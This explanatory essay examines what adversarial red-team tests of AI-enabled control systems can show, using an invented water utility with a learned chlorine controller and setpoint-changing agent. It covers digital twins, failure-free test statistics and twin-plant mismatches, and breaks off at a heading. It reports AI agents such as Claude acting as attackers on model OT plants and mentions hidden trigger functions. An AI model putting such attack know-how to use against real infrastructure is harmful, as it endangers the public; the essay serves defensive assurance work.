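# What Adversarial Testing Cannot Assure in AI-Enabled Control Systems

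## What is tested in a digital twin or staging network, and what is a pass taken to show?

A control system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that runs a physical operation, such as a power station, water works, railway or chemical plant. Engineers also call it operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology (IT). In an AI-enabled control system, a learned model or an AI agent predicts, recommends or sets what the equipment does. Some operators run an adversarial test, or red-team test, before such a system goes live, or pay specialists to do it. The testers try to make the system fail as an attacker would, within agreed rules. They work on a copy of the plant because a mistake on the real one could leave a town without water.

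*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s by having teams play the attacker against classified systems. The practice is still far from routine in industry. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which only 14% of industrial security leaders said they carried out routine technical validation, which includes red-teaming and threat hunting. Another 43% said this work was ad hoc or lacked major elements. The percentages are rough because the sample of leaders was small.

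### The layers of a control system

Engineers usually picture a control system as a stack of levels called the Purdue model, with the machinery at the bottom and the business network at the top. The table below follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries issued on 3 December 2025.

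| Level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of the data that train the models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Compact pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the software behind them | Early warning of equipment trouble |
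| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, stored readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT, planning, analysis | Language models and agents for workflow; threat detection |

Chlorine dosing shows how the levels work together. A sensor measures the chlorine in the water. A programmable logic controller, one of the small computers at level 1, compares the reading with a target value (the setpoint) and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. An operator at level 2 sees the reading on a screen and can change the setpoint. A level 3 database called the historian stores the readings, which staff on the business network use for planning.

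Most AI in this stack predicts or advises. The agencies place predictive models at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Agents, which take actions by themselves, are still rare. A 2026 survey by Nozomi Networks, a vendor of OT security monitoring, found that 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI in production for an OT security task and 16.2% had it in a pilot or proof of concept. Because these are security tasks, the figures don't show how many plants let an agent act on the process itself.

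### An example plant

In an invented example, a water utility uses a learned controller to set pump speeds and chlorine dose. An AI agent watches the plant and may change setpoints without asking, within a range set by the engineers. Before launch, testers run 300 attack scenarios in a digital twin of the plant. None produces unsafe water, which the utility defines as water with less than 0.2 or more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre at the plant outlet.

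The learned controller resembles systems that real utilities are trying. *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* (Water Online, August 2026) announces a full-scale trial of machine-learning control of disinfectant dosing at a wastewater plant, with Los Angeles County's sanitation districts among the partners. Research on drinking water is at an earlier stage. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) covers learned control of chlorine injection in a simulated network and mentions a 2025 competition on the same problem, with entries ranging from fixed rules to deep reinforcement learning.

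The agent is a riskier choice. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A utility that still gives an agent this much authority will rely heavily on the agent's test results.

### Copies of a plant

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular plant, kept in step with it by data from the plant. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term more loosely for any electronic representation of a real-world entity, even a process or a concept. Parada, Alcaraz and colleagues, in *Digital Twin for Adaptive Adversary Emulation in IIoT Control Networks*, require the twin and its physical counterpart to synchronise automatically in both directions. They give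 the usual reason for attacking a twin, which is that testers can let an attack run its course without disturbing the real plant. They add that a faithful twin is expensive to produce, so its builders always have a motive to leave things out. The water sector already has working twins. Yang, Rieger and colleagues describe a full-scale pilot at wastewater plants, with a controller that is partly learned and partly built from equations of the process.

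A staging network is a separate copy of the production software and network, on which engineers try changes before release. It should have the same logins, firewall rules and software versions as production, but it has no water. Testers can use it to find out whether an illegitimate command would get through. They have to work out the command's effect on the chlorine some other way, for instance in the twin.

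In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a physical controller of the type used in the plant to a simulation instead of to the pumps. The simulation sends the controller signals that look like sensor readings, the controller responds with a pump command, and the simulation calculates the effect and sends the next readings. The controller's timing and firmware are real, including any faults, but the process is simulated. How closely any of these copies behaves like the working plant is a separate and difficult question.

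The nine agencies say operators should begin on infrastructure built for testing, where a crude copy is acceptable because it allows quick repetition. As the system matures, they should move to more realistic equipment outside production, with hardware in the loop. Virtualised controllers, which run the controller's software on an ordinary computer, can speed up testing that doesn't need to model physical effects. The AI system should enter production only after "sufficient testing" outside it, and then for further testing. The agencies also tell operators to ask vendors what their own tests covered and whether the results depend on particular operating systems or protocols.

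They give no measure of "sufficient", so the operator has to supply one. They also advise operators to avoid exposing production data in test environments, which is hard to follow with a digital twin because the twin needs production data to stay current. A utility that wants to keep its twin current without exposing that data has to protect the twin about as carefully as its plant.

The agencies write little about red-teaming in the guidance. In a worked example about monitoring a predictive maintenance system, they list it as something to do regularly, alongside audit logs, anomaly detection and network controls. Even with all these measures, they write, risk "cannot be reduced to zero; incidents are inevitable," so operators need incident plans and safety procedures that cover both attacks on the AI and plain failures of it.

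### An adversarial test, step by step

At the example plant, the utility and the testers first agree on the scope. It covers the learned controller, the agent, the operator screens and the network between them, but not the chemical supplier's remote connection, which belongs to another company that has not given permission. The test results hold within the tested boundary, which is made up of the components in scope and the software versions, operating conditions and attacker positions that the testers try.

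The rules of engagement set which actions need permission, who can halt the test, and whether the operators on shift know that a test is under way. Operators who expect an attack watch their screens more closely than usual, so testers learn little about how they would perform on an ordinary night.

The attacker's starting position also varies. A tester may begin on the open internet with no prior access, on an office computer, or at an engineer's desk with a valid password. Starting deep inside the network saves time, since a team with two weeks can easily spend all of it trying to get past the outer firewall, but the test then doesn't cover the defences that the team skipped.

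A scenario consists of a starting position, a chain of steps and a harmful effect, such as too little chlorine during the morning peak. Testers take scenarios from records of past attacks and their own ideas about the plant, and software can produce variations on both. A reader therefore cannot tell from the total alone whether 300 scenarios are 300 different attacks or a dozen attacks with small changes.

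The pass criterion needs the same care. At the example plant it concerns the water, so a scenario counts as a pass if the tester reads every file in the historian but never changes the chlorine level, although a security manager would call it a break-in. If the utility had chosen "no unauthorised access" instead, the same 300 runs could have produced many failures.

In their report, the testers record what they tried, what happened and what the utility should repair. A useful report also explains why each attack failed. An interlock may have cut off the dosing pump, or the controller may have ignored a false reading. Or the testers' script may have crashed halfway, in which case the utility has learned nothing about its defences. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track findings, fix them in order of risk and verify that the fixes do not cause new problems. They argue that without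 this loop, red-teaming becomes a performance. But if the engineers change the controller after scenario 200, the first 200 results apply to a version that will never run the plant, and the testers would need to repeat those scenarios on the new one.

### Attacking the model and attacking the system

"We red-teamed the AI" can describe two different tests. In a model-level test, the testers target only the learned model. They give the chlorine controller misleading inputs and check whether it outputs a dangerous dose setting. In a system-level test, they may attack anything in scope, including the sensors, the network, the agent's permissions and the operators, and they judge the result by its effect on the water.

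The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and found that most AI red-teaming is done at the model level, because testers have limited time and a single model is a manageable target. They therefore miss weaknesses that arise only when the model exchanges data with other services. Participants also acknowledged that the field has no settled best practice. Majumdar and colleagues make a similar criticism and propose testing at both levels, with system-level work running from the first suggestion of using AI until the system is retired. At that early point, a red team would ask whether the plant needs a learned controller at all.

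A model-level result does not carry over to the system level, or vice versa. The example plant's controller could withstand every misleading input and the town could still get bad water if an attacker altered the dose after the controller calculated it. Conversely, testers might easily fool the model while a mechanical limit on the dosing pump keeps the water within range. The system-level result matters more to the people who drink the water, but the model-level result helps the engineers see how much they are relying on that mechanical limit.

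### A real exercise on a simulated water plant

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used the language model Claude to play the attacker against a model water treatment plant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the work in *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, and PNNL describes it in *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The work was meant to help defenders, who usually receive a written description after an attack and must rebuild the attack from it before they can check whether a new protection stops it. According to PNNL, rebuilding an attack can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, partly because a person has to fix repeated errors by hand.

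The team built an agent named ALOHA around Claude. A defender describes an attack in plain English, and the agent reconstructs the steps and runs them against the target in an isolated, offline environment. The defenders then adjust their protections, and ALOHA attacks again. The target was a scale-model plant that PNNL operates for CISA. PNNL equipped it with real pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and programmable logic controllers, so a tank can overflow. Air stands in for ozone and small lights stand in for the ultraviolet lamps, so disinfection is represented only by signals.

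The work on an attack chain of more than 100 steps took three hours, and PNNL estimates that it would otherwise have taken weeks, though no human team was timed on the same task. The two accounts differ slightly on what was done in those three hours. Anthropic describes reconstructing the attack, while PNNL describes defending against it. Even a much smaller time saving would change how people test, because a team that can repeat an attack the same afternoon can check every repair, and running 300 scenarios becomes practical.

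The exercise began from a description of an attack, though, so its speed applies to attacks that somebody can already describe. The researchers used AI as the attacker and did not test a learned controller. They used Claude Sonnet 4, which is well behind current models. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen.

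### Three claims that people read into a pass

The result at the example plant shows only that, in this twin, on these software versions and from these starting positions, 300 chosen attacks did not push the modelled chlorine out of its permitted range. By the time the result reaches the board, somebody has probably shortened it to "the system passed". CSET describes the same habit in AI testing generally, where people take an indicator of how a model might fail for a guarantee that it won't. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there is none, so CSET treats a red-team result as a snapshot under specific conditions.

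Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated claim is true. Readers tend to take a pass as showing that three claims are true, but each claim needs its own evidence.

A pass may be taken to show that the plant is safe, but an adversarial test covers only part of safety. CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean physical safety, where a failure can injure people or damage property, and "security" to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. An adversarial test examines security and, if the testers follow an attack through to its effects on the water, the part of safety that an attacker can threaten. Water can also become unsafe without an attacker, for example when a sensor clogs, a storm changes the river, or the model drifts because the plant no longer resembles its training data. The 300 scenarios include these events only if the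 testers added them.

A pass also does not show that the operator complies with the law. The agencies list obstacles to compliance that testing does not remove. Auditors may want to trace how the AI reached a decision, which can be difficult. AI systems may fall short of the safety certifications that critical infrastructure requires, and the international technical standards for AI mostly focus on office IT. The test report can be one of the documents in the compliance file.

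Last, a pass is taken to show that the safeguards work in daily use. Auditors call this operating effectiveness, which means that a safeguard has worked as designed, in real use, throughout a stated period. A few weeks in a twin do not meet that standard. Manual control is a good example, because the agencies want AI-enabled processes to be able to fall back on it or on conventional automation. In the SANS survey that Zorz reports, every security leader who answered expected the plant to keep running through a full compromise of its IT, 62% of them by temporary manual control. Among the 696 practitioners in the main survey, 15% said that their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The questions were not identical, and all the answers are self-assessments. Still, a utility that programs its twin so that the switch to manual control always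 succeeds is assuming something that many of the people who would do the work could not confirm.

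## How much does a series of tests without a failure prove?

The testers at the example plant ran 300 attack scenarios, and none produced unsafe water. A system that fails once in a thousand attacks will usually get through 300 of them, so this record does not show that the chance of failure is zero. It does make a high failure probability implausible, and a short calculation shows how high the probability would have to be.

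### The bound after n clean tests

Let p be the probability that one scenario pushes the chlorine out of range. If every scenario has the same p and the outcomes are independent, the probability of n scenarios in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, a clean run of 300 would happen about twice in ten million tries. With p at 0.1%, it would happen about 74% of the time. The utility can therefore dismiss the 5% but not the 0.1%. To find the dividing line, statisticians usually set the probability of the clean run at 5% and solve for p:

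(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all 300 scenarios, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability, p, is about 1%. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, this means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. People often misread the bound as a 95% probability that p is below 1%, but that conclusion would also require a prior belief about p.

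The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table of how many demands, or occasions on which a safety function has to act, existing software must have handled without a failure to support a claimed failure rate. At 95% confidence, a claim of at most one failure in 100 demands requires 300 demands without a failure, and a claim of at most one in 100,000 requires 300,000. At 99% confidence, the required numbers are about 50% higher.

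Whether 1% is small depends on how often attackers try. If p were 1% and attackers made 50 comparable attempts in a year, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The true p may be far lower, but the 300 scenarios do not rule out 1%. To lower the upper bound on that annual chance to 1%, the testers would need about 15,000 scenarios without a failure.

### From scenarios to hours

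Testers can count attacks, but a controller that sets a dose around the clock has no such natural unit. Engineers therefore state its reliability as a failure rate per hour. If the rate is constant, the probability of T hours without a failure is e to the power of −(rate × T). Setting this at 5% gives

T = −ln(0.05)/rate ≈ 3/rate

At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the example plant would average one dosing failure about every 11 years. To support a claim that the rate is that low, the utility needs about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it needs about 340,000 failure-free years.

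The second target, 10⁻⁹ per hour, comes from aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have roughly a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. They also mention an urban train processor with a requirement of 10⁻¹² per hour.

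*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) argues that no practical amount of testing can establish failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Its main example is a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

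Repairing faults during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. They extended the trend and found that the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

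Testers also struggle to establish how much redundancy improves reliability. If three separately written programs vote on every output and each fails once in a million runs, two of them should fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs, provided they fail independently. Testers can confirm independence only by watching for joint failures, which are too rare to observe. In one of Butler and Finelli's cases, the programs fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the testers might then assume independence and credit the system with a reliability about 300 times better than its real one. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. A utility that keeps a second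 learned controller as a backup faces the same difficulty, especially if both controllers learned from the same plant data.

None of this rules out a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli call the range from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ "moderate reliability", and their argument is about failure rates below that range. Ten identical plants could collect the 300,000 hours needed to support the claim in about three and a half years, if their conditions were similar enough for the hours to be pooled.

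Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other side and calculated what an observer should expect after a period without failures. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance of another t hours without a failure after t₀ clean hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before the system had an even chance of running a billion more.

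If we count scenarios instead of hours, the formula gives about a 14% chance that at least one of the next 50 comparable attacks on the example plant will succeed. The earlier figure of 39% is higher because it uses the largest p that is still plausible after the tests, while the 14% averages over all possible values of p. Even if a board asks for a single number, it should probably be given both.

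### A twin at 1,000 times real speed

The utility may not have to wait 34 years, because a digital twin is software and a fast computer may be able to simulate 1,000 hours of operation in one hour.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free time needed in the plant | The same time in a twin at 1,000 times real speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
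| 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

With 100 twins running in parallel, even the last row comes down to less than four years.

Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing works for slow systems. The expected test time grows with the number of inputs the system handles per hour and the time each test takes. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing cannot be accelerated much. A system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their aviation target. Chlorine dosing is closer to the slow system, so a waterworks can gain more from a fast digital twin than an aircraft maker can. Testers must also judge whether each output was correct, and Butler and Finelli caution that this can take longer than running the system.

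In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revised this part of their 1993 analysis because computers had become so much faster and cheaper. They accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. Other doubts then limit confidence, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the rule for telling a pass from a failure is right.

A rough calculation shows how much such doubts limit what a clean run can prove. Suppose the engineers think the controller is as likely as not to meet its target of 10⁻⁵, and see a 5% chance that the twin cannot reproduce the failures that matter, perhaps because its chlorine model is too forgiving. An endless clean run would prove that the controller is good if the twin can reproduce those failures, but would prove nothing if it can't. After such a run, the chance that the controller misses its target is therefore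 0.025/0.525, or nearly 5%, and more simulated years will not lower it. After the first fortnight, the utility would do better to spend its money on checking the twin.

A physical controller in a hardware-in-the-loop test runs at its normal pace, so a faster-than-real-time test has to leave it out and will miss its real timing and firmware faults. The AI agent can also limit the simulation's speed. If it acts every ten minutes of plant time and takes ten seconds to produce each decision, the twin can run at most 60 times faster than the plant, and the 12.5 days become about seven months.

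### What the formulas assume

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the test inputs resemble those in real use.

The results of adversarial tests can easily depend on one another. Suppose software generated the example plant's 300 scenarios as 25 small variations on each of 12 attacks, and the variations of an attack always succeed or fail together. The utility then has 12 independent results, and the bound rises from 1% to 22%.

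Even a slight suspicion that trials are not independent matters in long tests. Salako and Zhao modelled an assessor who is 90% sure that the trials are independent, gives a 5% chance that successes and failures come in clusters, and gives the other 5% to the opposite pattern, which turned out to make no difference. They calculated the lowest confidence in the system consistent with those beliefs as tests without a failure accumulate. It rises at first and then falls towards zero, because after a very long run without a failure the assessor has to seriously consider that the tests never reached the difficult conditions. In the extreme case of clustering, a system that misses a target of one failure in 10,000 could still have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there were.

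The assumption that the system stays unchanged is hard to meet with a learned controller. Daniels and Tudor stress that any change to the software restarts the count unless somebody can justify keeping the old data. If the example utility retrained its controller every month and relied on live operation alone, each version would collect about 730 hours. Even without a failure, those hours would only support the claim that the controller fails, on average, no more than once in ten days. A fast twin helps because the engineers can repeat the whole test for every version.

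When a fault is fixed after a failed test, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing than to start a fresh count. Salako and Muhammad (2025) recall this earlier result by Littlewood and Wright in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In their example, an assessor who initially treats every failure probability as equally likely wants to be 99% sure of 46 further successes. This takes 4,602 tests if none fail and 9,229 if one failure is on the record.

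The last assumption is that the tests match the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, regard this as the main problem with statistical testing, because it is difficult to judge whether the test inputs match the real ones. For ordinary operation, engineers at the example utility can draw flows, temperatures and demand in realistic proportions from its historian.

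A long record without failures can still omit the conditions that cause one. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. It starts on 1 March 2016 and by 28 February 2020 has run for 35,040 hours without a failure. The formula would then put its failure rate below one per 11,000 hours, with 95% confidence, but the program fails the next day. A profile for a four-year period must include a leap day, but engineers need to know which features of the calendar matter before they can include them.

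### An attacker does not draw inputs at random

The risk of an accident depends heavily on how often a dangerous input occurs. Suppose one combination of readings in a million makes the learned controller order an unsafe dose, and the controller calculates a dose once a minute. If the combinations occurred at random, the plant would meet a dangerous one about every two years. An attacker who knows the combination and can produce it does not have to wait, so the frequency that the tests were designed to measure has almost no bearing on the risk from that attacker.

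The figure of 39% for 50 attempts assumes that the attempts are independent and that p stays at 1%, which is no longer true if the attacker or the defender learns from earlier attempts. Suppose the plant has 100 possible weak points, one of them real. An attacker who never repeats a failed attempt has a 50% chance of finding it within 50 tries, and the attack then works every time until somebody repairs the flaw. The attacker may do some of this learning on another copy of the same product, where the utility cannot observe it. Learning can also favour the defender, because a failed attempt may trigger an alarm and lead the operators to close the route.

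Attackers can also plant hidden functions that run only under conditions they choose, as Daniels and Tudor describe. Software with such a function can work normally for years, and the statistics of its past behaviour contain no sign that it will change.

The testers chose attacks that they thought likely to work. If they were skilled, their 300 clean results are probably stronger evidence than 300 clean results from attacks picked at random. But nobody can calculate how much stronger without knowing how the team's choices compare with those of a future attacker, who may have more time and may know a flaw that the team did not.

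The utility can still use the 3/n bound if it specifies the population the bound applies to. If a program generated the 300 scenarios at random from a defined set of starting positions, actions and plant conditions, the utility can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the scenarios in that set succeed. This is useful, for example, for comparing two versions of the controller. If people chose the scenarios by hand, there is no defined population for the 1% to describe.

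### Moderate claims and cautious beliefs

Engineers disagree about how much these limits matter. Daniels and Tudor conclude that many software reliability models deserve no confidence. They note that the aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on these models, while IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing. Others often cite Littlewood and Strigini for a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but the two wrote in 2011 that they had never set one. They think the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

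Nuclear engineering offers the best examples of moderate reliability claims. Salako and Zhao cite the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where one part had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Supporting that target at 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests, a large but feasible number. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) applied statistical testing to a working control system that runs an experimental loop at a test reactor in Idaho.

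Tests are also good at catching very bad systems. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, 300 representative runs have a 95% chance of exposing it. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the first Space Shuttle software had a fault with a more than 1% chance of appearing at start-up, and that the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had one that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have revealed the Ariane 5 fault.

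To go beyond this, an assessor has to combine the tests with other evidence. In Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior (a set of probabilities for the possible values of p) and updates it after each test. But few people can justify a complete prior. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observe that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they receive frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do; specialists in critical software get very little feedback.

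Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports, such as a 90% probability that the software has no dangerous faults. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the worst prediction. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that under the worst prior in this case, the software is either perfect or fails with one particular probability q. The worst q is an intermediate value, because a few tests would have exposed a very high q and failures would almost never occur with a very low one. With a 90% belief in perfection and 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance of getting through 100 further demands is above 95% even in the worst case.

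The table applies their formula to the example plant, on the generous assumption that the attacks are independent and representative. It shows the result of the same 300 scenarios without a failure for three different beliefs.

| Belief before the tests that no attack of this kind can succeed | Worst-case chance of at least one success in the next 50 attacks |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4% |
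| 10% | 16% |

The same test results give answers that differ by a factor of about 25. If a utility reports 0.6%, that figure mostly reflects the utility's own confidence in the design.

A more cautious assessor also needs more tests. In Salako and Muhammad's example with 46 further successes, the number of failure-free tests required rises from 4,602 to about 46,900 if the assessor commits only to how much probability lies in each of three broad ranges of p. They acknowledge that claims of extremely high reliability will still depend heavily on the prior.

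A single failure can reduce confidence even more. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the assessor's evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor would practically never fail in one of these ways, one failure of that type reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. With stronger evidence about each type of failure, confidence can recover, but in one of the paper's cases this takes about 10¹³ further decisions. An assessor who records the failure but not its type would calculate a much quicker recovery and trust the monitor too soon. This is a reason for the example plant to record whether the agent stopped a safe dose or let an unsafe one through.

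The method is sound, but it needs a defensible prior. Bertolino and Strigini think a prior belief of 90% or more in perfection is plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a specific behaviour that a formal proof excludes. A learned controller is not that simple, and an AI agent that can change setpoints is even less so. The interlock that cuts off the dosing pump when chlorine is too high may be simple enough.

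The interlock can also have a less demanding target, because it rarely has to act. Bertolino and Strigini calculate that a protection system with two demands a year and one failure per 1,000 demands has a 94% chance of working every time for 30 years. By the 3/n rule, a utility can support that failure probability with 3,000 tests without a failure. Those tests would cover the faults and surges that occur in normal service, but not inputs chosen by an attacker who can falsify the interlock's sensor reading.

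## Does the twin or staging network behave like the real plant?

The 5% chance that the example plant's twin cannot reproduce the failures that matter was a guess. To improve on it, the utility has to consider each difference between the twin and the plant and ask whether an attack that fails in the twin could succeed in the plant because of it.

The data link between a twin and its plant can cause them to differ. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026) distinguishes a digital model, which people update by hand, from a digital shadow, which receives live data from the plant, and a true twin, which also sends data back. During an adversarial test, a malicious command in a true twin could travel over this two-way link to a real pump. Careful testers cut the link, but the twin then stops following the plant and may be two weeks out of date by the end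 of a two-week test. Live data can also be wrong. If the plant's chlorine sensor reads 0.3 milligrams per litre too high, the twin starts from the same wrong value, and an engineer who compares the two will see good agreement despite the error.

### Chlorine, sensors and pumps

Chlorine reacts with other substances in the water, so its concentration falls on the way to the outlet. In a simple model,

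C = C₀ × e^(−kt)

where C₀ is the concentration just after dosing, t is the travel time and k is the decay rate. Suppose the water takes four hours to reach the outlet and the engineers set k in the twin at 0.1 per hour, using winter data. An attack cuts the dose to 0.4 milligrams per litre. In the twin, the water leaves the plant with 0.27 milligrams per litre, which is above the limit of 0.2, so the scenario counts as a pass. In summer, when the real k is 0.2 per hour, the same attack leaves 0.18 milligrams per litre and the water is unsafe.

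Ordinary operation can hide this error. To reach a target of 1 milligram per litre at the outlet, the plant's controller doses 2.2 milligrams per litre and the twin's doses 1.5. Both outlets then show 1, so engineers would notice the discrepancy only if they also compared the doses.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sets out a framework for judging what a test environment can show. The framework calls for separate evidence about each feature that a claim depends on, so an accurate model of water flow is not evidence that the twin models the dosing pump accurately. A simulated pump often delivers exactly the dose the controller sets, while a worn real pump delivers less. So after an attack that interrupts dosing, the twin may return to a safe chemical level within minutes, while the plant may take an hour.

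Sensor noise limits how sensitive an alarm can be. With clean simulated readings, engineers can set an alarm to sound at a deviation of 0.05 milligrams per litre, and it will catch nearly every false reading that the testers inject. In the plant, ordinary noise would set off the same alarm all day. The operators would raise the threshold, and the alarm would then miss some of the false readings it caught in the twin.

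### Timing and network traffic

A simulation usually advances in fixed steps and waits for every calculation in a step to finish, so no command ever arrives late. In the plant, a programmable logic controller reads its inputs and updates its outputs many times a second, and a correct command that arrives after its deadline can make the process less stable. Singh and colleagues warn that the average delay hides this problem because the rare long delays cause the damage. Chlorine levels change over minutes, so dosing can tolerate delays that pump-speed control or an emergency stop cannot. A hardware-in-the-loop test includes the real controller's timing, but the plant's network delays remain simulated unless the testers reproduce them too.

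Heavy network traffic can also stop information from arriving. In *SEAL-DT*, a framework for building and checking security-related twins, Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues (2026) simulated forged messages sent to a traffic-signal controller. Under ideal conditions, the detector received all three forged messages and raised an alert for each. When the simulated attacker sent 50 messages in quick succession, the queue overflowed, 47 messages never reached the detector, and the detection rate fell to 6%. Over 100 runs with varied conditions, the detection rate averaged 28%.

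A team that had tested only the ideal conditions would have reported perfect detection. In every run, a separate safety gate stopped the untrusted messages from affecting the traffic signal, whether or not the detector detected them. The percentages come from a simulation, and Varlamis and colleagues do not offer them as estimates for a real junction. They do show how much a result can change when testers vary the network conditions without changing the detector.

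### A mismatch that every check missed

Staging and the plant end up running different software versions whenever somebody updates only one of them. Updating the simulator can also change the results. Singh and colleagues therefore want testers to record every version, including those of the test tools, so that others can repeat the test.

Matching versions would not have prevented the failure that CrowdStrike, a security company, caused on 19 July 2024. Its program runs on customers' Windows computers and watches for attacks. Between full releases, CrowdStrike sends the program small files of detection rules. The company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) acknowledges that one of these files caused a widespread outage. The file contained no AI, and the company describes this kind of rule as separate from the program's AI features.

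According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault dated from February, when developers added a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that passed data to the rules supplied only 20 values. In all the test rules, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The new type passed 12 fixed automated test cases and a stress test. The first few rule files of the new type also worked on customers' computers, because they had the same wildcard.

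On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. A validation program had approved the rule, but that program also expected 21 inputs. When customers' computers applied the rule, the company's software there tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The company had not released the rule in stages, so it could not catch the crashes on a small group of computers first.

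One test computer running the actual July file would probably have crashed almost at once. Running the 12 test cases more times would not have exposed the fault, and neither would running them on a perfect copy of a customer's computer, as long as the testers kept the wildcard. CrowdStrike has since added tests with a specific value in every field, a check that the number of inputs matches, a test of every new rule, and staged releases.

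The example utility could easily make the same mistake. Suppose every scenario in the twin sets the status of the backup chlorine sensor to "healthy", because that is the default. Testers then learn nothing from the 300 clean runs about what the controller does when the status changes. They can look for such gaps by listing the inputs that never vary across the test. They should also run each new configuration file in staging, even if the program that reads it has not changed.

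### Connections, accounts and people

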